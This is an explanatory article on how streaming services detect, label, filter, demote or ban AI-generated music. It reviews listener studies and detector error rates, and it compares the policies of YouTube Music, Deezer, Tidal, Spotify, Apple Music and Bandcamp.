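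Detectors of AI-generated text can wrongly flag some groups of writers far more often than others. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, from 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly classified about 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The non-native speakers used simpler and more predictable language, which the detectors treated as a sign of AI. Music detectors rely on different signs, but an overall false-positive rate of 1% could still hide a rate of 10% for one group of musicians. A service would therefore need to check whether mistakes are concentrated in particular genres, such as electronic music with heavily processed vocals.

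Missed songs cause harm more slowly. Listeners keep hearing AI-generated music without being told, and a fully AI song that escapes detection keeps its share of the subscription money. In the example, the detector misses 750 songs a day, or more than 270,000 a year. Most would get few plays, but one popular act that goes undetected can matter more than all of them. The leaked study named several such acts.

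Diab declined to tell the Financial Times how much AI music YouTube has, but he said its financial effect on artists was not yet significant, according to Constantin. If so, YouTube can tolerate missing some generated songs while it makes sure it does not take money from human musicians. Diab also said that "low-effort music" had been diverting money from human artists, so the record companies that lobbied for the payout rule will probably press for stricter detection.

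## Whether listeners can tell, and what a label changes

A label is most useful to people who cannot hear that a song is AI-generated. The most quoted evidence that listeners cannot tell comes from a survey of 9,000 adults that the research firm Ipsos ran for Deezer in October 2025 in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Participants listened to three tracks, two fully AI-generated and one human-made, and said which they thought were AI. Wendel announced for Deezer in November that 97% had failed.

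### What the 97% figure measures

Participants had to judge all three tracks correctly to pass. As O'Brien explained in The Verge article *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, someone who got two right failed, just like someone who got none.

Even people with a fairly good ear are likely to fail under this rule. The table shows how many would fail if everyone had the same chance of judging each track correctly and the three judgments were independent.

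| Chance of judging one track correctly | Share who would fail the test |
|---|---:|
| 50% (guessing) | 87.5% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 80% | 49% |
| 90% | 27% |

Guessing alone would therefore produce most of the 97% headline figure, but people did worse than guessing. In this simple model, they were right about each track only 31% of the time, so the tracks must have misled many of them.

The test used three rock tracks, two AI-generated and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Listeners failed if they misjudged a single track, even if they recognised both of the AI-generated ones and only mistook the Juicy Lucy track for AI.

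O'Brien got the tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people. Only one passed, but 43% of the individual judgments were right. Several people said one song was so obviously AI that they suspected a trap and answered that it was real. Ten people are too few to establish an accuracy rate. The test also used only three rock tracks, which can't represent music in general even if thousands of people hear them.

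### Controlled listening tests

A Brazilian team ran a more careful test in the summer of 2025, reported in *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025). They paired each of a set of songs that Suno users had shared on Reddit with a song by an independent artist, taken from a collection gathered in 2019, before Suno existed. Each participant heard two random pairs, two pairs of very similar songs, and a fifth pair that checked attention by using the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony as the human piece. The researchers kept the 308 people who recognised the Beethoven and knew none of the other songs.

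Participants identified the AI-generated song in a random pair 53% of the time, statistically no better than the 50% expected from guessing. When the two songs were similar, they were right 66% of the time, or 75% if the songs had lyrics. A similar human song probably gives people something to compare the generated one with. Participants who commented on the singing, the sound or the production were also more likely to be right.

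These percentages leave out everyone who answered that both songs were AI-generated, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. With those answers included, 34% of answers were correct. Choosing at random among the five possible answers would be correct 20% of the time.

AI-generated songs are harder to spot on a streaming app, where people hear one song at a time and nobody has asked them to listen for AI.

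Participants did somewhat better if they had played an instrument for more than ten years or already knew about AI music services. Older participants did worse, and formal music lessons brought no clear advantage. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, asked 71 people with musical training whether short melodies came from a person, an AI model or both together. They correctly identified about 45% of the human melodies, against 33% expected by chance, and were close to chance on the AI and joint melodies. The melodies came from one composer and a small model trained on his work, and they lacked the singing and production that might show that a Suno song is AI-generated.

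Whether listeners can tell also depends on the generator. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, asked one group of listeners to rate AI-generated instrumentals from 1, "definitely AI", to 6, "definitely human". Tracks from Suno averaged 3.64, just on the human side of the midpoint, and those from Stable Audio averaged 2.88. In blind votes for *Melody or Machine*, Batra and colleagues found that listeners judged songs from Udio and Riffusion more realistic than human-made ones. Newer songs from Suno and Udio also beat older ones from the same services. Stammer and colleagues used Suno v3.5, and the Brazilian team's songs date from February 2025 or earlier. Listeners would probably do worse with songs from Suno's newer v6.

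### The same music under different labels

Researchers can test what a label does by playing people the same recording and changing only what they say about who made it. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviews 18 listener studies, including several of this type. Attributing music to AI lowered ratings in several of them, made no difference in others and occasionally raised them. The reviewers considered the studies too varied to combine into one average effect.

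Genre may explain some of the disagreement. In *AI composer bias*, from 2023, Shank and colleagues told listeners that a piece of electronic music was by an AI or by a human, and found no effect on how much they liked it. With classical excerpts, listeners liked the music less when told it was by an AI. The researchers' explanation was that electronic music already sounds like AI, so listeners are less surprised to be told that an AI composed it.

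Studies with German-speaking listeners fit this pattern. In *When Music is Made by AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) first tested 425 people and found that telling listeners electronic dance music was AI-generated did not lower their ratings, whether or not it had vocals. They then tested 1,248 regular listeners of pop and electronic dance music, who heard human or AI-generated songs with or without being told which they were. Those who were not told slightly preferred the AI-generated songs and would pay as much for them as for the human ones. Disclosure reduced listeners' wish to hear a song again and the amount they would pay. In their summary, *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), the researchers attribute this mainly to the pop listeners.

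A study in Singapore, however, found no such penalty for pop. Hedrih (2025), in *An "AI" label fails to trigger negative bias in new pop music*, reported that 64 students listened to eight Suno songs, half of which were randomly presented as human-made. The students reported more happiness, interest, awe and energy when they believed a song was by AI, and the label did not reduce their wish to hear it again or buy it. They heard only 30 seconds of each chorus, and such a small sample could have missed a modest penalty.

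Stammer and colleagues found no difference between the 15 genres they covered, which ranged from bossa nova to doom metal. Their 178 participants each rated how much they liked 18 tracks, all made by AI. One group knew the tracks were AI-generated and gave an average score of 2.88 out of 5. Another group believed the tracks came from film soundtracks and gave an average of 3.18. A third group expected a mixture of human and AI music and had to guess which was which. Its average was 2.87.

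Merely suspecting AI therefore seems to have lowered the music's scores as much as a definite label did. The word "soundtrack" may also have raised the second group's scores, because people associate film music with skilled composers and large orchestras. The gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for personality, musical background and attitudes to AI. Attitudes to AI predicted liking better than any other characteristic they measured.

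Musical training appears to matter less. In one experiment in He and Sun's review, 120 people watched classical piano performances with identical sound and rated them lower when they believed an autonomous piano was playing. Stammer and colleagues note that this effect did not depend on musical expertise. In another study, professional musicians had more negative attitudes to AI music than other people, but information about the composer did not consistently change participants' ratings of the songs.

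The experiment closest to YouTube Music's design is *Is there a "mind" behind the music?* (Wu and Holmes, 2026). In it, 300 American adults listened to one-minute piano clips with "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI" on the screen throughout. People often imagine a story while listening to instrumental music, and participants did so for 57% of the clips labeled human and 50% of those labeled AI, regardless of who had actually composed them. The difference is modest, and the study did not include songs with lyrics, which usually supply much of the story.

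### Liking a song and playing it again

In *Liking Without Endorsing* (2026), Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe of the University of Dayton found that before listening, people expected to enjoy AI-generated music less than human music. After listening, the difference shrank, but people remained less willing to replay or share the AI-generated songs.

The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) reports that 88% of consumers preferred human-made music in the abstract. Within 60 seconds of listening, they rated the same song as highly with an AI label as with a human one, but they were still 15–25% less willing to endorse it when it was labelled as AI. Poe's explanation was that people like the music but "don't want to be seen liking it". Embarrassment could explain why they would not share a song, but it is a weaker explanation for why they would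 not replay it alone. Some listeners may object to AI music on principle.

What people say they would do is still only a rough guide to what they will do. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story presented as the work of either a human or an AI. Readers rated the supposed AI story lower, but they spent as much time on it and would pay as much to finish it. Music may work differently, since Friedrichsen and colleagues found that disclosure lowered willingness to pay. A lower rating does not necessarily mean that fewer people will play a song.

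### What listeners want and what they do

In the Deezer survey, 80% of respondents agreed that fully AI-generated music should be clearly labelled. Among streaming users, 73% wanted to know if a service was recommending it to them. Respondents had taken the listening test at the start of the survey, and 52% felt uncomfortable about not being able to tell the difference. This may have increased support for labels, which respondents could express without giving anything up.

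Answers about behaviour were less consistent. Of the streaming users, 66% said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, while 40% said they would skip it without listening. The two figures add up to 106%, so at least 6% said both.

Many people may also underestimate how much AI-generated music they hear. In the survey, 58% of streaming users believed their service had never recommended any to them. Yet more than half of the people who switched to Deezer a year later already had at least one AI-generated track in their playlists. These were different groups of people, and some may have added the tracks knowingly, but the two figures suggest that a label would surprise many listeners.

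Deezer has labelled AI-generated music since June 2025, so its streaming figures give some idea of listening after labels are introduced. In November 2025 the company said that fully AI-generated music made up about 0.5% of its streams, and that up to 70% of those were fraudulent. Without the fraudulent streams, the share is at least 0.15% of all streams. On the figures Wendel gave in October 2026, it is at least 0.15 to 0.45%.

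There is thus no sign that people abandoned AI-generated songs once they had labels. But uploads also rose steeply that year, which could have hidden a fall in plays per song. Because Deezer excludes these songs from its recommendations, the label's own effect is even harder to isolate.

A service could measure that effect directly by showing the label to a random half of its listeners and comparing how often each half skipped, saved and replayed the same songs. Neither of Deezer's announcements includes such a comparison. YouTube could run one in its own app, and the results would be more useful than another survey.

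Chart success is weaker evidence. Some people evidently buy AI-generated music, but a chart position does not show how many of them knew how it was made. The German broadcaster DW reported that a virtual act reached number one on the country digital song chart in November 2025, and that a record label signed another, Xania Monet, for $3 million. Velvet Sundown was popular on Spotify before it admitted to being a "synthetic music project".

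### Songs without a label

Labels on some songs could also change what people believe about the others. Psychologists have found that warnings on some news headlines make people trust the others more. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines, and participants judged the remaining false ones to be more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. In a second study, about which headlines people would share, the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, and a missing warning no longer looked like a sign of approval.

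The music experiments described above compared an AI label with a human one, or with no information. They did not measure whether labels on some songs made the unlabelled ones seem more human, so applying the results about headlines to YouTube Music is an inference. Songs, unlike headlines, do not make claims that can be true or false, so people may have less reason to read anything into a missing label.

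Listeners would be partly right to trust unlabelled songs more. Suppose 50 of 100 new songs are AI-generated and a service labels 40 of those 50. Of the 60 unlabelled songs, 50 are human-made, so an unlabelled song has an 83% chance of being human-made, compared with 50% for a song picked from all 100. But a missing label doesn't prove that a song is human-made. The leaked record company study found popular AI acts among the unlabelled songs, and those acts would gain most if listeners assumed that every unlabelled song was human-made.

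They might gain some affection as well as trust. In the study by Stammer and colleagues, people most liked the AI-generated tracks that seemed most human. The correlation was strong (0.78, where 1 is a perfect match), but the cause could run either way, since people may assume that a track they enjoy must be by a human.

### A label that appears after the song starts

Forty percent of streaming users told Ipsos they would skip AI-generated music without listening. YouTube Music's label doesn't let them do this, because it appears on the player screen once a song has started. At best, they can look at the screen and skip within a few seconds.

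The label probably has less effect because it appears on the player screen, when people may already be enjoying the song. In Edelblum and Poe's experiments, people were most reluctant before they had heard the music, and the difference in their ratings disappeared after a minute of listening. A label in search results or beside each song in a playlist would reach people while they were still choosing. The label on the player screen should therefore do less to prevent a first play than to discourage people from saving, replaying or sharing the song.

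Laboratory studies also make labels hard to miss. Wu and Holmes kept the label in the middle of the screen for the whole clip, and participants could not move on until the clip ended. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) tested labels in a setting closer to everyday reading. In that study, 2,870 British adults saw the same news article with either a real photograph or an AI-generated image, with or without a credit or label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed, and participants were poor at remembering where the picture came from.

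People may pay even less attention to a small notice in a music app, so the experiments probably overestimate how much YouTube Music's label will change everyday listening. The label should matter most to people who already dislike AI music and check the screen when an unfamiliar song comes on.

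## Labels compared with filters, demotion and bans

YouTube Music labels AI-generated songs but leaves listeners to avoid them on their own. Several other services go further. Some demote AI-generated songs, recommending them less often or not at all. Some let listeners hide them, and some pay no royalties on them. Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, bans them.

### Deezer's exclusion and its planned switch

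Deezer has kept fully AI-generated songs out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists since 2025. This applies to every listener, and Wendel mentions no setting for opting in to such recommendations. The songs are still in the catalogue, and anyone can search for one by name, save it to a playlist or open it from a friend's link.

By October 2026 Deezer had also put AI labels on more than 14 million albums. In 2025, people discussing the new labels on Deezer Community, the company's forum, noted that they could block AI acts only one at a time, and some asked for a single switch to block them all.

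Deezer announced a filter for AI-generated music on 13 October 2026, the day before YouTube Music introduced its label. The filter will be off by default. When turned on, it will hide fully AI-generated tracks and albums, "and the related artists", from the listener's search results. Deezer promised to release it worldwide before the end of 2026 but does not appear to have launched it by early December.

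Deezer's announcement gives a future date for the switch and does not mention the playlists that listeners make. But *Deezer va permettre à ses utilisateurs d'exclure la musique générée par IA* (2026), from the French site L'Internaute, reported that listeners could already use the switch and that it covered their playlists as well as their searches.

The announcement promises more than it describes, which may explain the confusion. Its headline offers to let people "fully exclude AI-generated music from your streaming experience", but the announcement mentions removing songs only from search. Deezer already keeps the songs it has detected out of recommendations and editors' playlists. Those songs can still appear in listeners' own playlists, other users' playlists and shared links. As described, the switch would not stop an AI-generated track in a listener's own playlist from playing.

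Deezer has also not published a rule for which artists count as "related". An invented performer with 60 generated albums is an easy case, but a singer who has recorded five albums and then releases one song made with Suno is harder to classify. If Deezer hid her whole profile, people with the switch on could not find the five albums by searching for her. A band could even disappear from their search results because of a generated song falsely credited to it. Deezer presumably plans to hide only artists whose music is mostly or entirely generated.

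Deezer withholds royalties only from streams it considers fraudulent, so uploaders still earn royalties when real listeners play AI-generated songs. Deezer calls excluding AI-generated songs from recommendations a "first step" in protecting the money it shares among musicians, and says that removing them or refusing to pay for them would require "careful consideration".

### Tidal's switch and royalty rule

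Tidal, a smaller streaming service, published its AI policy on 29 June 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*, Tidal stopped paying royalties on wholly AI-generated music that day and planned to start adding an "AI" badge and removing fraudulent AI tracks on 15 July. The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music. Here's how other streaming platforms compare* (2026) dates the royalty rule to 15 July as well, but Music Business Worldwide gives a separate date for each part of the policy.

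Under this rule, a wholly AI-generated recording earns nothing even if thousands of genuine fans play it. Its maker also cannot sell it to fans through Tidal Upload, the company's tool for independent artists.

Tidal's listeners can turn off AI-labelled recordings in the app's settings. According to Tidal's *AI Policy*, the recordings then won't play and will drop out of the listener's personal recommendations, usually within a day, though album recommendations can take a few days to update. Until then they appear greyed out. Because the setting blocks playback, it should also work on songs in a listener's own playlists, which Deezer's planned switch may not cover. BGR described Tidal's setting in September, so L'Internaute was wrong to call Deezer's switch the first on a streaming service.

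Tidal acts only on recordings that are wholly AI-generated, because detection software is limited and the company wants "to avoid false positives". It acknowledges on its help page that some tracks that are "99% AI-generated (or less)" may remain unlabelled. Tidal intends to include "substantially" AI-generated recordings once detection becomes more reliable.

The company considers how the recording was made and takes no action over AI-generated compositions. A band that plays a song written by a chatbot can therefore earn royalties as usual, but a poet who has Suno set her own poem to music and sing it may earn nothing from the recording. One Deezer user complained in 2025 that Deezer's labels also took no account of lyrics written by people.

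Tidal does not run its own detection. TechRadar's *Tidal just drew a line in the sand on AI music* reports that Tidal said it was working with "an external partner" but did not name it. Tidal also expects distributors to identify AI-generated music before delivery and says it will begin to enforce this. Listeners can report songs that should have a label.

Musicians can appeal against a Tidal label, but the instructions are stricter than the rule. The instructions are for musicians whose track Tidal wrongly identified as wholly AI-generated and who "did not use AI to create the recording". A singer who generated only the violin part with AI does not meet the second condition, even though her recording is not wholly AI-generated. Tidal's staff might accept her appeal anyway.

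### Spotify's rules for songs and profiles

Spotify treats AI in a song separately from AI in an artist's identity. Artists can choose to declare how they used AI in a song, and Spotify promised in a 2025 announcement on Spotify Community that these declarations would not affect recommendations. Some users there wanted a switch for AI music like the one for songs with explicit lyrics.

On 11 August 2026 Spotify introduced an "AI Persona" label for artist profiles that look human but are not (Carman, 2026, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*). Artists could declare themselves from that day, and the labels were due to appear from mid-September. Spotify also looks for undeclared "photorealistic AI-generated identities". Artists can appeal, and listeners can see whether the artist or Spotify applied the label.

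Spotify's label appears on the profile, in search results and beside tracks in playlists, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*. Listeners can therefore see it before they press play, which they can't do with YouTube Music's label. Spotify's label also has a much larger effect, because Spotify keeps all music from AI Personas out of its automatic and editorial playlists, except for listeners who follow the profile or search for it.

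Spotify says the label is about "the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made". A guitarist who plays everything herself could therefore lose her recommendations if she appears in generated photographs as an invented man. Someone who uploads Suno songs under his own name and photograph could keep his, unless he uploads so many that Spotify's spam filter catches him. The rule suits Velvet Sundown better, because its creators distributed generated photographs of band members who did not exist.

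An artist who admits to being an AI Persona loses recommendations on Spotify, so Spotify cannot rely on honesty alone and has to review profiles itself. Disclosing AI use in Spotify's song credits carries no penalty, but it also doesn't reduce how often listeners hear the song. Neither Carman nor Michigan Public mentions AI Personas losing royalties.

### Apple Music's required tags

Apple's AI tags were optional when the company introduced them in March 2026. They cover the artwork, the recording, the composition (including the lyrics) and the music video. In August, Apple told its partners they had to add a tag whenever AI created "a material portion of the content", according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music will soon get visible labels for AI-generated content*. The visible "Made With AI" labels were to follow "later this year", and MacRumors' *Apple Music to Label AI-Generated Songs* noted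 that Apple gave no specific date.

"Material portion" covers more songs than YouTube's "primarily" and far more than Tidal's "wholly". A record label may well have to tag an otherwise human recording that has generated strings in every chorus. Artwork has its own tag, so a studio recording with a generated cover could need one too. It is not clear whether listeners would see the difference between that album and one made entirely with Suno.

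Apple had not explained how it would enforce the requirement or what would happen to untagged songs, according to The Next Web's *Apple Music will label AI songs*. Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, has said that the company has its own detection system but still relies on music companies to disclose AI use.

Apple did not mention a filter, demotion or any change to royalties in its August message. One of the most popular comments on MacRumors welcomed the labels as a way to filter by hand, because they would make it "easy to see which 'artists' to block". Another reader wanted a built-in filter, pointing out that Apple Music is "a paid service!"

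### Bandcamp's ban

Bandcamp banned AI-generated music in January 2026. The Fader reported that the ban covers music made wholly or in substantial part with AI, but Relix's *Apple Music Launches AI Transparency Tags* said it covers only completely AI-generated music. Bandcamp asks listeners to report suspicious uploads, which its support team reviews.

This method would not work for a service that receives 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day. It is more practical for Bandcamp because fraudsters have less reason to upload there. Bandcamp pays artists when somebody buys their music, so a fraudster would have to buy his own songs and lose Bandcamp's commission on each sale.

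The policy of Qobuz, a high-quality audio service, is less certain. The Fader wrote that Qobuz prohibits fully AI-generated content, but also that its software labels such tracks in both new releases and the older catalogue. A service that prohibited all such tracks would have little need to label them. Music Business Worldwide gave a more plausible account, reporting that Qobuz said it would label AI-generated tracks and remove those that impersonate artists or manipulate streaming figures.

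At the permissive end, SoundCloud neither labels AI songs nor withholds money from them, according to The Fader's comparison in June. It has also added AI tools for musicians to its service.

### The rules side by side

The table shows the services' announced rules in early December 2026.

| Service | How it identifies AI | Threshold | Listener control | Recommendations | Royalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
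| YouTube Music | Own software and music companies | "Primarily" AI-generated | Label on the player screen | Label has no effect; low-quality AI music demoted | No subscription money for "fully AI" songs |
| Deezer | Own software | Fully AI-generated | Label; search switch due by end of 2026 | Excluded for everyone | Withheld only from fraudulent streams |
| Tidal | Outside partner, distributors, listener reports | Wholly AI-generated | Label; switch that stops playback | Removed for listeners who use the switch | None |
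| Spotify | Artists' declarations; own review of profiles | AI-generated identity, for AI Personas | Label on profiles, in search and in playlists | AI Personas excluded unless followed or searched for | No announced change |
| Apple Music | Record labels and distributors | "Material portion" made with AI | Label due by end of 2026 | No announced change | No announced change |
| Bandcamp | Listener reports and staff review | Wholly or substantially AI-generated | None needed under a ban | Not allowed on the site | Not allowed on the site |

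These services can treat the same song very differently. Suppose a musician writes a song, generates the singing and backing instruments with Suno, and adds her own guitar solo. Apple Music requires a tag. YouTube Music should label the song but can still pay her from subscriptions. Tidal should do nothing, because the recording is not wholly AI-generated. Spotify's treatment depends on whether she uses her own face. The song would probably break Bandcamp's rules.

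### The work a label leaves to listeners

Labels suit people who have no fixed view about AI music. A parent may want to know that a lullaby is AI-generated and still play it. Tidal gave a similar reason for accepting AI-generated music, saying that listeners "should have the autonomy to choose the type of content they consume".

A listener who wants to avoid AI-generated songs on YouTube Music has to decide whether to skip each one, and skipping one doesn't stop the app from playing another straight afterwards. She could avoid them on Tidal by changing one setting.

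A label also does little to slow uploads or fraud. The automated accounts that produce fraudulent streams play songs whether or not they are labelled. Filters and demotion have the same weakness, since fraudsters can send these accounts straight to their own songs without relying on recommendations. They lose money only if the service detects the false plays or stops paying for the songs.

Tidal's royalty rule removes the reward for uploading wholly AI-generated songs, at least when Tidal detects them. A fraudster could respond by adding a sampled instrument to every track or by switching to other easily produced audio, such as recordings of rain. Deezer's rule is harder to avoid because it applies to fake plays of any recording. But it doesn't address AI-generated songs that real people play because they think a person made them.

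### How much demotion matters

Few people search for an invented singer they have never heard of, so Deezer is probably right that excluding AI-generated songs from recommendations reduces listening. But Apple Music's figures suggest people might not listen to the songs much anyway. Schusser said more than a third of the service's monthly uploads were fully AI-generated, while AI music made up less than 0.5% of listening.

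AI-generated songs account for 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer, a higher share than Apple reports, although most of those streams are fraudulent. The comparison is rough because Apple has not explained how it calculated its figure or whether it excluded fraudulent plays. Apple may also demote AI-generated songs without having announced it.

Even so, AI-generated songs can make up a small share of all listening and still be a large problem for some people. Demotion would have helped the YouTube Music subscriber who found them in six out of ten recommendations. It also protects people who would never open a settings menu. Its disadvantage is that the service decides for everyone, including listeners who enjoy AI-generated music and want to discover more of it.

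### What a mistake costs a musician

The harm from a false positive depends on what the service does after it has identified the song. Suppose a singer's song gets 10,000 plays a month. Recommendations and editors' playlists bring in 6,000 of them, searches bring in 1,000, and the other 3,000 come from people who have saved the song. The service then wrongly identifies the song as fully AI-generated. If 20% of listeners use a filter, and they had played the song as often as everyone else, she would lose the following:

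| Measure | Plays lost | Royalties lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Excluded from recommendations | 6,000 | 60% |
| Hidden from search by a filter | 200 | 2% |
| Blocked from playing by a filter | 2,000 | 20% |
| No royalties | 0 | 100% |
| Banned | 10,000 | 100% |

These numbers are invented, but the order of the first two rows would hold for most musicians who depend on recommendations. A filter loses a musician only the listeners who turn it on. Deezer's exclusion already applies to every listener, so its new switch should add fairly little to the harm from a mistake. Over time, the exclusion would probably hurt her more than the table shows, because people who never hear a song cannot save it.

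A label alone would harm the musician less than most of these measures, but it would probably still hurt her, because some listeners will skip her song or think less of her. She can see the label and complain about it. A filter is harder for her to notice, because her song disappears for some people and she sees only a drop in plays. Services that offer a filter should therefore keep the visible label as well, as Tidal does.

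Appeals reduce the damage if they are quick. A musician who wins an appeal after three months has still lost three months of new listeners, and the first months usually matter most for a new release. Tidal and Spotify both offer appeals, but Wendel's account of the Deezer switch does not describe an appeal process.

### Songs that get past a filter

Missed songs are more embarrassing for a service with a filter than for one with only labels. A listener lacks some information if YouTube Music fails to label a generated song, whereas Deezer breaks its promise to remove such music "completely" if its switch lets one through. A filter cannot hide songs that the service has not identified, and the leaked record company study found unlabelled songs by well-known AI acts on both Deezer and Tidal.

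People who use a filter may also be easier to fool. Any AI-generated song that still reaches them has escaped detection, so it will have no label. Because they expect the filter to leave only human music, they have less reason than other listeners to question what they hear.

Filters miss some AI-generated songs, which is a good reason to describe them carefully. Tidal's help page says listeners can turn off "AI-labeled recordings", which is accurate even if some AI-generated songs have no label. Tidal also lets listeners report songs it has missed. An imperfect filter can still be very useful. A listener who would otherwise hear 100 AI-generated songs in a year will probably be glad to have a filter that removes 90 of them, provided nobody told her it would remove them all.

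### Musicians who use AI openly

A filter for AI-generated music hides the work of someone who spent a month on one song along with that of someone who uploaded 10,000 overnight. Tidal's royalty rule also treats the two alike, though the company has acknowledged the debate over whether songs from "fairly and properly licensed" models should earn royalties. Suno trained its newest model partly on licensed music, so the question already applies to existing songs.

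The complaint is fairly weak against an opt-in filter. A listener who turns it on has decided she does not want AI-generated music, however much care went into it, and no musician has a right to her attention. The complaint is much stronger against Deezer's exclusion of AI-generated songs from recommendations, because listeners who do not object to AI cannot opt out of it.

Services could instead demote songs that are uploaded as spam. Spotify's spam filter looks for mass uploads, duplicates and artificially short tracks, whether or not AI made them. This approach would spare musicians who use AI without spamming, and would catch someone who uploads thousands of recordings of household noise made without AI. It would not help listeners who dislike AI-generated music on principle.

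Limiting a filter to fully generated songs protects AI-assisted musicians and should reduce mistakes. But many listeners will be annoyed that partly generated songs still get through. Someone who turns on the filter to avoid synthetic singing will still hear it in songs where a person played the drums.

A stricter filter could use declarations like Apple's, which cover songs that are only partly AI-generated. Record companies now lose nothing by declaring an AI-generated choir, but with this filter they would lose every listener who had it on for that song. Some companies would stop declaring small uses of AI, making Apple's labels less reliable for everyone else. A service could limit this by checking declarations with its own detection software, although such software is least reliable on partly generated songs.

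### The filter YouTube is reportedly developing

YouTube may be planning its own filter. According to ROMBO Magazine, TechCrunch reported in October that the company was working on an option to filter out AI music. ROMBO gave no date for the filter, and YouTube does not appear to have announced or released it by early December. YouTube's 4 December announcement was about payouts and the detection of singing voices.

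If YouTube added a filter, it could hide every song labeled as "primarily" AI-generated, a broader group than Tidal or Deezer hides. Listeners would find this rule easy to understand, but it would hide more songs that people partly made, and any dispute about the meaning of "primarily" would also be about lost listeners. YouTube could instead hide only songs in the "fully AI" category from its payout rule, but subscribers who turned on the filter would then still see AI labels on some songs.

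The filter would also have to cover recommendations and the automatic queue, because subscribers were complaining about AI-generated songs there. A filter that worked only in search, as Deezer's switch is supposed to, would do little for them, since YouTube Music does not keep all AI-generated songs out of its recommendations.

A filter would have to catch fan uploads too, because otherwise listeners would still come across sped-up copies of the songs it hid.
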